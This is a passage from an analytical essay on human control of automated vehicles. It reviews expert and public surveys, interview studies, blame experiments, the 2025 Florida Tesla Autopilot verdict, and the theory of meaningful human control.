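Transport specialists also see problems with how people use the automation already on sale. *Safety in motion*, a study by the research firm Economist Enterprise, surveyed transport professionals and road users in ten countries that make most of the world's vehicles. Industrial Automation India's *Nine in ten people feel safe on the road* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of the professionals named misuse or misunderstanding of driver-assistance systems as the greatest cause of safety problems, while another 24 per cent considered features that distract people from the road the most serious risk.

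Many professionals thought marketing contributed to this. Sixty-five per cent said advertising may overstate what the systems can do, and 62 per cent said it implies that users can pay less attention. Drivers who get that impression can end up treating a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3.

Brembo, an Italian brake manufacturer, supported the study. Il Sole 24 Ore also reports that only 3 per cent of the professionals named mechanical failure as a leading cause of incidents. That result favours a company that sells mechanical parts, but Brembo's interest is no reason to reject the figures, and the finding about misuse is consistent with the experiments on supervised automation.

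It is unclear from this finding whether these specialists want more human intervention or less. Someone who blames misuse could call for better driver monitoring, or could conclude that cars should stop relying on drivers. The published results also do not separate engineers from other professionals. The gap between specialists and the public varied by country. In Japan and South Korea, 84 per cent of road users and 70 per cent of professionals considered daily travel safe, compared with 94 and 18 per cent in Brazil, China and India.

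### Why technical experts might be more sceptical

If the split in the *Driverless Futures?* survey is real, technical experts may be more sceptical because they know more about how people fail. That knowledge cannot fully explain the split, since at least 49 per cent of the British public doubted riders' reactions but still wanted someone to be able to take over. If it did, we would also expect social scientists who study drivers to be the most sceptical. The survey included 16 people who researched the social side of the technology, but it grouped most or all of them with regulators and hobbyists, so the group's average does not show their views separately.

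Non-specialists are also aware of human limits. *A comparison of the views of experts and the public* (2023) combined interviews with 11 experts, in fields including engineering and optometry, with a study of the public. The negative themes included the complexity of monitoring and the loss of skills, but most people in both groups were enthusiastic about the technology.

Developers also know more about the cars, but this does not make them certain the cars will cope. Of all the experts surveyed, 42 per cent expected self-driving vehicles to struggle with pedestrians crossing the road, and 36 per cent expected them to manage well. An expert can doubt the car and still think a hurried takeover is worse.

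By the rule applied earlier to the two test-car crashes, a takeover is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of a crash without it, exceeds *q*, the chance of a crash with it. Suppose one engineer trusts the car and puts *p* at 0.1 per cent and *q* at 1 per cent. Another distrusts the car but distrusts drivers more, and puts *p* at 2 per cent and *q* at 3 per cent. Both would reject the takeover and give the same survey answer. Researchers would have to ask about *p* and *q* individually to separate knowledge of the system from knowledge of human limits.

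Professional interest could also explain these answers. A company that sells driverless rides gains from the belief that nobody needs to take over, and 29 of the 37 technical experts worked in companies. The other eight were researchers with no commercial role, too few for a useful comparison. Some evidence suggests that simple self-interest is not the explanation. Only 11 per cent of the experts thought technology companies should regulate self-driving vehicles. Rezaei and Caulfield found no measurable difference between academics and private-sector staff in their overall opinion of the technology, although that question was about whether the cars were ready, not who should control them.

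General enthusiasm for technology may also explain the experts' attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average optimism about technology was 3.66, compared with 2.34 for the British public and 2.85 for the American public. Because most of the experts were men, Tennant and colleagues also compared them with the men in the most optimistic tenth of the public. These men scored 3.68 in Britain and 3.81 in the United States, and their general attitudes to self-driving vehicles were much like the experts'. The experts' attitudes may therefore reflect, in large part, the outlook of people who choose to work with or read about new technology, rather than their expertise.

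The British data partly support this explanation. Of the 912 people who wanted cars that never need or allow human intervention, 77 per cent thought the technology should be developed, compared with about 46 per cent of everyone else. But only about 28 per cent of all those who favoured developing it wanted such cars, so enthusiasm alone probably doesn't explain technical experts' scepticism about human intervention.

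The optimism scale partly measures the opinion it is meant to explain. Two of its five items are about whether machines are taking over roles that humans should have and whether people are happy to rely on technology for their safety. Anyone who wants humans to be able to take control from the vehicle is likely to score lower on these items for that reason alone.

Finally, the experts may have pictured different cars, because the survey's definition covered a range of vehicles. The statement about slow reactions, for example, described a car that asks its rider for help. An engineer who works on robotaxis might have imagined a passenger grabbing the wheel, while a regulator might have imagined a Level 3 driver at a motorway exit. The statement that vehicles should drive without "needing or allowing" intervention also combines two demands, so a person who wants a car that never needs help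 but always allows it cannot give a clear answer.

Experts' views on intervention may depend as much on the type of car as on the type of expert. When Rodak and colleagues asked about cars that hand control back to the driver, both groups considered an override essential. When Rezaei and Caulfield asked about cars that can drive anywhere, nearly half of the professionals preferred to have no steering wheel. The studies' samples and questions differ too much to prove that the type of car caused this difference.

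Researchers can pursue some of these questions with existing data. Stilgoe (2025) deposited the British, American and expert responses from *Driverless Futures* with the UK Data Service. The British sample is large enough to test how optimism relates to the wish to take over, controlling for age and gender. The expert sample is too small for a similar test of profession. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between technical and non-technical experts would take about 390 people in each group, ten times as many as took part. Researchers would also need to tell them the car's level of automation and whether its occupant is a driver or a passenger.

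## How experts justify their views in interviews

Most technical experts in the *Driverless Futures?* survey doubted that they would want to take over from a self-driving car, but the published results don't include their explanations. Interviewers can ask for reasons and challenge them, and researchers have interviewed engineers who build automated vehicles, specialists in how people drive, and a group drawn from several fields. Each team asked about something different, so the interviews are more useful for understanding experts' reasons than for counting how many experts share them.

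### Forty-six experts on machines that kill

For *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), Milford, Elger and Shaw at the University of Basel interviewed 46 experts between March 2022 and July 2023. Thirty-three had worked directly on automated vehicles, for example by writing motion-planning software, running a company that makes the vehicles or testing them on public roads. Ten worked in related engineering fields such as traffic management and robotics. The other three regulated the vehicles in Switzerland, the European Union or an American state.

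The interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers asked whether an automated vehicle that makes a life-or-death choice differs from a human driver who makes the same choice. They used imagined crashes in which somebody has to die, and pressed participants to justify their answers. They left "decide" undefined to learn how participants understood it. They labelled passages in the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into themes. They kept recruiting until new interviews stopped producing new themes.

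This method is good at finding the range of reasons but poor at measuring how common each one is. Sixteen participants said that a fatal decision by a car really comes from outside it, usually from its designers. The other 30 did not bring this up, but the researchers did not ask them whether they agreed, so many more might have accepted the point. Milford and colleagues conclude that most of the experts had fundamental doubts about letting cars make these decisions, but they publish no count that supports "most".

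Almost all the interviewees have technical backgrounds. The project's entry in the Swiss research catalogue SWISSUbase, *Proactive Ethical Approach to Responsible Automation (PEpp)*, describes the people it studies as "technically informed stakeholders such as programmers and engineers". The sample includes only three regulators, too few to compare with the technical experts. The interviews therefore show that technical experts disagree with one another, but not whether they differ as a group from lawyers, ethicists or psychologists.

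The interviews were about killing, not about taking over control of the vehicle. Someone who distrusts a machine's decision has a reason to want a person involved, but that person could be an engineer at a desk instead of the driver.

### Why some would leave it to the machine

Several participants preferred the machine because they had a low opinion of how people act in an emergency. One argued that a driver with no time to think can only react by reflex, which is not "a real decision", while a car with good sensors can understand the scene. Others said that machines stay vigilant, do not get tired and can pass on what they learn to other vehicles.

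The Mountain View crash supports the argument about reflexes, but a reflex can also be right. In Tempe, braking would probably have been the right response. The argument also depends on the car correctly interpreting what it senses, which Uber's car did not do.

Participants who preferred the machine said their preference depended on better systems than existed at the time, and one thought the technology was still "very far from that". Waymo's safety record has since made their case much stronger for ordinary driving, but it does not show how well a car would choose between two victims, because such choices are too rare to appear in crash statistics.

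Two participants mentioned other advantages. One said that an operator could make every car in a fleet slow down near a school from the next day, while changing local drivers' habits might take 40 years. The other thought a bereaved family might accept a death more easily if there were no "face to blame", but said that people naturally look for someone to blame, so the absence of a culprit could equally make the loss harder to bear. Milford and colleagues leave that question open.

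Some participants thought people should judge a machine more strictly because of its advantages. One argued that a car with more information than a driver, and more time to use it, should meet a higher standard. Another said that a programmed choice involves an intention that a reflex lacks. On this view, a company whose software kills a pedestrian by following a rule to swerve has made a choice, unlike a driver who swerves in panic and kills someone by accident. This helps explain how someone can expect the machine to do better than a driver and still feel uneasy about it.

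### Why others want a person in control

One group of participants objected that cars lack empathy, intuition and gut feeling. One of them found it hard to imagine a machine with a moral compass and called the idea "just weird". The objection is weaker in an emergency, because a driver with one second to act has hardly any time for empathy either. Empathy can matter more when engineers decide in advance how a car should behave, such as how slowly it should pass a school or how much room it should give a cyclist, and they can use their own empathy to do so.

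Six participants worried that nobody can trace why a car did what it did. Two participants said they would prefer the machine if they knew how it would act or could follow its reasoning. Human drivers are not transparent either. After the Tempe crash, the car's records were clearer than the conflicting accounts of what the driver had been looking at. But a record of what software did may not explain why, especially if the software learned from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

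Other participants disliked the idea that every car would decide the same way. One said each human driver would choose differently and considered this variety valuable. Milford and colleagues observe that ethicists rarely defend variety for its own sake, and suspect the participant was applying ideas from statistics to a moral question.

A more practical version of the worry is that every car could make the same error. Suppose 10,000 cars come to the same unusual junction. If each human driver has an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading it, about 100 will crash. If the cars instead share software that has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it, the expected number of crashes is also 100, but either all 10,000 cars crash or none does. A real company would probably stop its fleet after the first few crashes, but a single fault can still reach every car, as it did before Waymo's recall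 over closed freeway lanes.

The same uniformity means a whole fleet can be slowed near a school by the next day. Uniformity is therefore a good reason to have people who can quickly stop or correct a fleet, but a weak reason to have a person ready to drive each car.

Participants who wanted humans to stay responsible also had different kinds of control in mind. One said that a person must approve either the rule a car follows or the action it takes, and compared this to military systems in which a person checks the result. Most crashes leave too little time for a person to approve the action, but people can approve the rule months before the car encounters a situation where it applies.

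Another participant wanted any user to be able to "exclude the system" and do things themselves. This is the clearest demand for an override in the published interviews, and it came from the same largely technical group as the argument that human action is only a reflex. The quote does not show whether the participant meant a sudden emergency or would give the same power to a passenger who cannot drive.

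### Do these views contradict one another?

Milford and colleagues point out several apparent contradictions. For example, some participants said both that designers make the car's decisions and that the car decides very differently from a human. These claims are compatible if "decide" has two meanings. The designers choose how the car will select its actions, and the car selects them on the road. A chess program's moves likewise depend on its programmers' work, but it may play unlike any of them.

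Participants also said that nobody could trace some decisions, but still held designers responsible for them. These views can be compatible. Engineers choose a learning system's training data and goals but cannot predict everything it will do. A company can be responsible because it released a system whose behaviour it could not predict. It is harder to identify the particular person whose choice led to the death.

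A participant can both complain that a car has no empathy and find the idea of an empathetic car weird. Both views support the conclusion that cars should not make moral choices. They conflict only if the participant also wants cars to make those choices well.

The wish for variety is harder to reconcile with control by designers. A programmer who writes one rule for a whole fleet removes the variety that human drivers provide. The programmer could randomise the cars' choices, but Milford and colleagues consider this ethically problematic. Ethicists have also discussed letting each owner choose a car's moral settings. That would restore some variety, but a pedestrian's safety would depend on the settings each passing car's owner had chosen.

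One participant compared a car that kills someone to a lion, which people do not judge by moral rules, and also said that the machine "is acting for someone else". The comparison fails at this point because, unlike a lion, the car has people who design it and sell rides in it.

Some of these tensions may come from the interview method. The researchers encouraged participants to explore their opinions, so they recorded them thinking aloud as well as stating settled views.

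### Who should choose the rule, and how

The Basel team has published two other papers from the same interviews, which add detail about how the participants think but no new participants. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) covers the 24 experts who worked in Switzerland. When asked whether their personal morals would be a suitable guide for programming a car for a crash, two experts said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework, and fourteen thought a broad group should write it, with members from industry, government, universities or the general public.

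Experts can believe that designers make a car's decisions without believing that designers should make them alone. One programmer would refuse to program a car for a moral dilemma without clear guidance. For this programmer, human control means that society settles the rule before an engineer writes the code, which would not require anyone in the car to intervene.

*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) examines how all 46 experts reasoned about two imagined crashes. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, and the car can either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The researchers then changed details, such as the number or ages of the people, to see whether the experts changed their minds.

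Thirteen experts kept their opinion in both cases, 27 changed it in at least one case or wavered, and the other six avoided the question. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives at stake, ten to the rules of the road and ten to who was responsible for the risk. These counts do not rank the principles by importance, because the researchers adapted their challenges to each person's first answer.

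Many of the experts relied on practical as well as moral arguments. Two favoured steering towards one person instead of a group, partly because a group's movements are harder to predict. Another said that a car needs a simple instruction to stay between the white lines, because programmers could not list every exception. One expert preferred machines to human drivers because a machine "actually obeys the rules".

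Eight experts would not let the car swerve onto the pavement, no matter how the researchers changed the scenario. They argued that the occupants had accepted the risk of travelling by car and the pedestrian had not. The researchers did not ask about overrides, but the same reasoning would count against an occupant who takes over and steers onto the pavement to escape a crash, though not against one who brakes.

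### Twelve researchers who study drivers

The Basel engineers mostly discussed what a machine should decide. In *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (2017), Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues asked what should be left to the driver. In April and May 2015, they interviewed twelve researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most were psychologists, and the group had an average of 19 years' experience.

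The twelve researchers edited their own statements and became co-authors of the paper. It therefore represents their views accurately, but these are considered public positions rather than spontaneous answers. Nine of the researchers also worked on the same European project, so some agreement was to be expected.

The experts agreed that a car could be unsafe if it relieves people of driving but requires them to monitor it and take back control. They also agreed that any car up to Level 4 should show its driver what it can do and which mode it is in, and should switch safely between automated and manual driving. At Level 4, this matters for private cars that drive themselves only on some roads.

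They did not agree on what the person should do in the meantime. The table gives six of their answers.

| Researcher | Preferred role for the person |
|---|---|
| Neville Stanton | Keep driving, with automation in the background to correct mistakes, until cars need no supervision |
| Thierry Bellet | Drive with an automated co-pilot, stay involved while the car drives, or give up all responsibility on dedicated roads |
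| Bart van Arem | Do other things, in a car that can reach safety by itself |
| Karel Brookhuis | Keep practising manual driving, and use Level 4 or 5 cars only in separate lanes |
| Marieke Martens | Take over on request at first, and become a passenger once the car has proved that it can cope |
| Jan Andersson | Ideally none, because going straight to Level 5 would avoid most of the problems |

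Stanton and Andersson both start from the fact that people are poor at monitoring machines. Stanton concludes that people should keep driving for now. Andersson concludes that cars should ideally do without human drivers, although he expected manufacturers to move gradually through the lower levels of automation. Since both men accept that drivers monitor badly, evidence of this cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how to avoid relying on a human monitor.

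Natasha Merat doubted that automation would improve safety as long as cars are designed to let people intervene. Nick Reed argued that if a car can deal safely with a driver who ignores a takeover request, full automation "cannot be far behind". Critics of manufacturers now use much the same argument for skipping Level 3. Maxime Flament predicted that no company would sell a Level 3 car unless the car could stop safely without the driver, and thought that Level 3 cars might never reach the market. They have since gone on sale, but under international rules that require them to be able to stop in this way.

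Stanton also drew on the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the pilots misunderstood the situation and stalled the aircraft with their control inputs. Even trained professionals can therefore make a failure worse by intervening. Stanton blamed poor communication between the aircraft and its crew, and did not conclude that pilots should be unable to intervene. He noted that neither pilot realised the other was also using the controls, which did not move to show it. He advised carmakers not to build a steering wheel that stays still while the car steers itself.

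Some of the researchers Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed said that automated vehicles should not go on public roads until they were proven safe. Only months later, in October 2015, Tesla introduced Autopilot, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. Kyriakidis and colleagues acknowledged that the interviews did not fit well with this pace of development. They described a disconnect between academic research and industry, and admitted that even experts may underestimate how fast companies move.

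Some of the forecasts were too cautious. Brookhuis expected automated vehicles within ten years, but only on separate routes, for example as slow vehicles carrying goods. By 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers through ordinary traffic in San Francisco. However, these errors in forecasting the technology do not refute the experts' claims about people. Tesla's decision to sell Autopilot showed that the company was willing to rely on drivers to supervise it, but it did not show that drivers could do so reliably.

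Kyriakidis and colleagues also asked why their field had given the same warning since at least 1951, when a report on air traffic control described people as poor monitors. They wondered whether the field had made little progress or had a lasting duty to warn. The later driving experiments suggest that the warning is sound, but manufacturers cannot determine from it whether to involve the driver more or remove the need for a driver.

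### Overtaking a cyclist

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about an ordinary delay, whereas most discussions of intervention concern emergencies. Twelve of the experts were from universities and six from industry, and their fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law.

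The researchers first asked experts what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and takeover requests. The idea of sorting human reasons comes from the theory of meaningful human control. They then showed the experts a video of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid the car to cross into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

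Five experts predicted that the driver would take control and pass the cyclist, mainly to save time or out of frustration. At least one said they would do so themselves. Several thought the car should cross the lines on its own, arguing that following the cyclist would disrupt traffic, annoy the passenger and make the cyclist nervous about the car behind. Only one expert, the sole specialist in automated vehicle law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. This person's view cannot represent legal experts in general, and the researchers did not otherwise compare technical and non-technical experts.

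The expert who would take the wheel had earlier warned that uncomfortable passengers might intervene and create a risk. These views can be consistent, because a driver who has followed a cyclist for a minute has had time to look at the road, unlike someone who grabs the wheel in alarm. But the expert may also trust their own reactions more than other people's, as some of the British public do.

Overtaking may also have been less safe than some of the experts assumed. Suppose the car normally travels at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h. Staying behind the cyclist adds 90 seconds per kilometre to the trip. If the car has to gain 25 metres on the cyclist between pulling out and pulling back in, it spends 4.5 seconds in the opposite lane and travels 50 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed would also travel 50 metres, so the overtaking car needs at least 100 metres of clear road, plus a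 margin for error. An empty opposite lane may not provide this if the road bends or rises ahead, which is often why a no-overtaking line is there.

Unlike in the takeovers from the earlier calculation about test-car crashes, the car here is not about to hit anything, so the driver accepts some risk of a crash to save time. If the driver misjudges the gap, the cyclist and the people in an oncoming car are also in danger, though they gain nothing from the takeover.

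The experts' answers also depended on what kind of car they imagined. Those who assumed the driver could take over tended to predict that the driver would do so. When experts assumed there was no manual override, they gave other reasons for overtaking, such as emissions and public acceptance. One expert said British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling at less than 10 miles per hour, and expected the car to overtake in that case. If the car can legally overtake when an impatient driver would, the driver has less reason to intervene.

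Suryana and colleagues propose that a car should always put safety first and normally obey the law, but be able to break a traffic rule when that is safe and obeying it would defeat other important aims. This could prevent many overrides, but a company would have to decide in advance which rules its cars may break and when. The Basel participant who wanted cars to stay between the white lines opposed this because the list of exceptions has no obvious end. A programmed exception would also apply to every car in the fleet, whereas a driver who crosses the line makes an exception only once.

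### Performance, human limits and responsibility

Most of the reasons in these interviews concern the car's performance, people's limits or responsibility for the result. The table gives examples of each.

| Kind of reason | Basel experts | Human-factors researchers | Cyclist study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Cars sense more and do not tire, but lack intuition | Nobody has yet proved the cars safe in mixed traffic | A car that follows rules too strictly can disrupt traffic |
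| Human limits | Action in an emergency is only a reflex | People monitor badly and lose their driving skills | Designers should not depend on a driver who is always alert |
| Responsibility | A person must approve the rule or the action | Few people would want to be liable for a system they cannot fully control | Designers should provide a safe fallback |

The interviewers asked different questions in different years, so the differences between the columns do not show how the professions differ. The human-factors researchers talked about monitoring because they were asked about drivers, and the Basel experts talked about empathy because they were asked about killing.

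New evidence affects these kinds of reason differently. A good safety record can persuade someone who objects that the cars are unproven, and a series of crashes can change that person's mind back. Arguments from human limits change more slowly, because people are unlikely to become much better at watching a machine that seldom fails. Those limits are a reason to keep the driver involved throughout if the car cannot reach safety alone, but a reason not to rely on the driver at all if it can.

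Crash statistics are much less useful for answering arguments about responsibility than arguments about safety. Someone can accept that automated cars kill fewer people and still insist that a human must answer for each death. That person could be an executive who approved the software rather than a passenger who can steer. An engineer can therefore want humans to remain responsible and also want to stop passengers from taking control of the car.

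The desire to get to work on time fits none of these categories, but it may explain more real overrides than all of them. Impatience also led to some of the unprompted takeovers in the Level 3 experiments. A car that overtakes cyclists as readily as its owner does might remove that motive, but a better crash record or a clearer law on responsibility would not.

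## Who answers for the outcome: the arguments of ethicists and lawyers

Some engineers in the Basel interviews wanted a human to remain responsible for what a car does, even if no one inside could drive. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether keeping a person at the controls achieves this.

One argument for keeping a human in control starts from what people expect after a death on the road. The victim's family wants an explanation, and somebody may deserve punishment. A machine can't feel remorse or go to prison, so a human has to answer for the death. But it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. So if humans are to answer for automated driving, a human must stay in control of it. Otherwise there may be deaths for which nobody can fairly answer, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

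Critics reply that a person can be legally in control of a vehicle without having enough control to be fairly blamed for a crash. A driver may have a steering wheel and a legal duty to watch the road, but only one second to notice a hazard, understand it and act. Putting that person in the driver's seat gives prosecutors someone to charge who could not have prevented the death.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision and absorbs the force, which protects the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb blame in the same way, even if nobody planned it. When the system fails, the operator takes the legal and moral impact, which partly protects the technology and its maker.

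The Tempe case only partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, but an attentive driver would probably have had time to act. The idea of a crumple zone helps identify misplaced blame, but it does not settle how much blame a careless driver deserves.

### Blame when both driver and car fail

If operators absorb blame that belongs elsewhere, we would expect people to blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested this in five studies with US participants, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described cars with a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to correct the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. In the key scenario, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the standby driver did not step in, and the pedestrian died. Participants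 rated each driver's blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of the crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description of the crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing five people and killing one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

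The human got more blame than the machine every time, but the size of the gap varied widely. The representative sample, which is the most reliable, gives the weakest support for the paper's title. The human scored about 68.5 in that sample and the machine about 66, a gap that is small but too consistent to be chance. The newspaper format cannot explain why the gap shrank, because Study 4 used the same format and found a gap four times as large.

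Another result comes closer to measuring a moral crumple zone. In Study 2, when a machine drove alone and killed the pedestrian, participants gave it 75.6 points of blame. When a human was on standby and also did nothing, the machine's blame fell to 59.5, although it had made the same mistake.

Participants were less forgiving of a driver, human or machine, when the other driver had not erred. If the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian, they blamed the standby driver more, by about 64 points in Study 1. Whether the standby driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. A safety driver who causes a crash by overriding a car that was driving safely, as Waymo's driver apparently did in Mountain View, could therefore expect most of the blame.

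None of these stories mentioned whether the human had a realistic chance to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) added that detail in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read about one crash in which a partially automated car had driven well for a long time before reaching a situation it could not handle. The car signalled its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately, but Robyn failed to do so.

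In one of five versions of the scenario, Robyn was paying full attention. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading news articles, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were.

Participants understood that a distracted driver is less aware and less able to take over. But this did not measurably change how responsible they held the driver, and they did not shift any blame to the manufacturer. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer scored about 56 points lower than the driver, and the car about 65 points lower. Participants blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

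Some of these answers are defensible. A drunk driver can't brake in time either, and nobody excuses them for it, because they chose to drink before driving. Many participants reasoned similarly, writing that Robyn had chosen to use the car, knew it needed supervision and should have followed the manual. This argument is fair when a driver opens a news article, but weak when a driver's mind wanders after an hour of watching the car drive itself. People don't choose to daydream, and research on vigilance suggests that few people could avoid it.

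Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about that research, so they do not know whether it would have changed any minds. Half of the participants were 25 or younger, and most had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. The comparison of long and short distractions is also doubtful, because the long daydream lasted "a few seconds" in the published description.

Earlier studies they cite found that people blame the vehicle or its maker when the occupant has no wheel, pedals or button to override it. Together with the experiments by Awad and colleagues, these findings suggest that fitting an override can move blame from the company to the occupant, even if the occupant could never have used it in time. Passengers who want a steering wheel in a robotaxi may not realise that having one could lead people to partly blame them for a crash.

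### A Florida jury divides the fault

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when the driver and the car both fail, and argued for national safety rules instead. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided such a case.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road with Autopilot on. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering itself. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car drove past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides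 Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

There is strong evidence against the driver. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it at that speed. He knew that the car would not stop at signs and that watching the road was his job. The victims' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even in a car without Autopilot.

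There is also evidence against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or warn McGee about them. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash with only a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering feature was for highways, but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

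Before the trial, Tesla asked the judge to rule that McGee was the only substantial cause of the crash. She refused, because an injury can have several legal causes. She thought there was enough evidence that both Tesla and McGee had contributed, including McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (The Express Tribune, 2025). McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he does not pay his share of the award.

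The jury blamed the driver more than the company, as one would expect from the experiments, but it was not lenient with Tesla. Jurors heard experts explain at trial how Autopilot makes drivers complacent, which participants in the blame experiments were not told. That testimony may explain why the jury was not more lenient, though Tesla attributes the verdict to evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other crashes and the company's handling of data, which it considers irrelevant and prejudicial. One verdict is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

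Other victims may find it harder to win. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the car's own driver, and most American states give nothing to a claimant who bears most of the fault. If McGee had been the one injured and had suffered $10 million of harm, he would receive $3.3 million in a state that only reduces the award by the claimant's share of fault, and nothing in a state that bars claimants who are mostly at fault. A company could then design a system that reliably makes its drivers careless, yet pay damages mainly when those drivers hit someone else.

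Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The argument has some merit, because pressing the accelerator was a human override that left McGee in charge of the speed while the car still steered. The two sides dispute whether it also disabled the automatic braking. But Tesla had designed a car in which a driver could take over half the task and stop watching the road.

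In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups warn more broadly that manufacturers will leave out safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. A car designed to brake for obstacles outside its lane, for example, could also brake for hazards that aren't there and cause a crash behind it. This is a reasonable objection to one of the victims' three complaints about the design. It is weaker against the other two, because keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads and checking that drivers are watching would not cause false braking.

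In a decision made public in February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict and held that the evidence "more than supported" it (The Independent, *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In September the victims' side urged that court to keep the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw it out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

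The court could also reduce the damages but keep the jury's finding of fault, including its 67-to-33 split. Tesla argued in its motion that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, and that the Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation. The first cap would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million, and the second would reduce it to about $85 million.

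### Control without a hand on the wheel

Courts divide fault after someone has died, whereas philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" want to make sure beforehand that the people who will have to answer for a system can also influence what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it philosophically in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

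Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. When a car approaches a school as children come out onto the pavement, their safety is a reason to slow down that the driver, the parents and the town council would all recognise. The car tracks that reason, whether or not anyone touches the brake, if it slows because there are children near the kerb and would not have slowed if the pavement had been empty.

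Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they may have to answer for it. Suppose the same car fails to slow because its software can't recognise children behind parked cars. If an engineer knew of this weakness and a manager approved the car for school routes anyway, the failure traces back to them. If the engineers never tested for it and the owner believed the car could see everything, nobody fully meets the condition, and the company should not have released the car.

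Someone can therefore hold the wheel without having meaningful control. A driver who has supervised a car for an hour, does not know its limits and gets a second's warning fails the tracing condition. A robotaxi with no wheel could satisfy both conditions if it responds to the right reasons and its managers understand its weaknesses. The theory still requires human control, but not necessarily by a driver.

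In the Florida crash, the car detected a stop sign and a person but did not act on either, so it failed to track the most obvious reasons to brake. Tracing leads to both McGee, who knew his duties but overestimated the car, and Tesla, which had records of how he used it. The theory explains why both can be responsible, but it offers no way to calculate a 67 and 33 percent split of responsibility.

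It also leaves open whose reasons count. An impatient owner has a reason to overtake a cyclist, but the cyclist has a reason to be left alone, and a car cannot track both. And in a large company, hundreds of people may each understand part of the system while nobody understands enough to answer for it.

### Testing the idea on Tesla drivers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to make the theory testable by applying its two conditions to interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. For tracking, they looked at whether the car's behavior matched drivers' own reasons, above all safety. For tracing, they looked at whether drivers understood the system and their responsibility for it, and whether they could take over when they had to.

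They found both kinds of failure. The cars did not always drive as safely as users expected, and some users did not understand the system well enough, or pay enough attention, to be a dependable backup. By this standard, a Level 2 driver can be fully responsible under the law while having only partial control.

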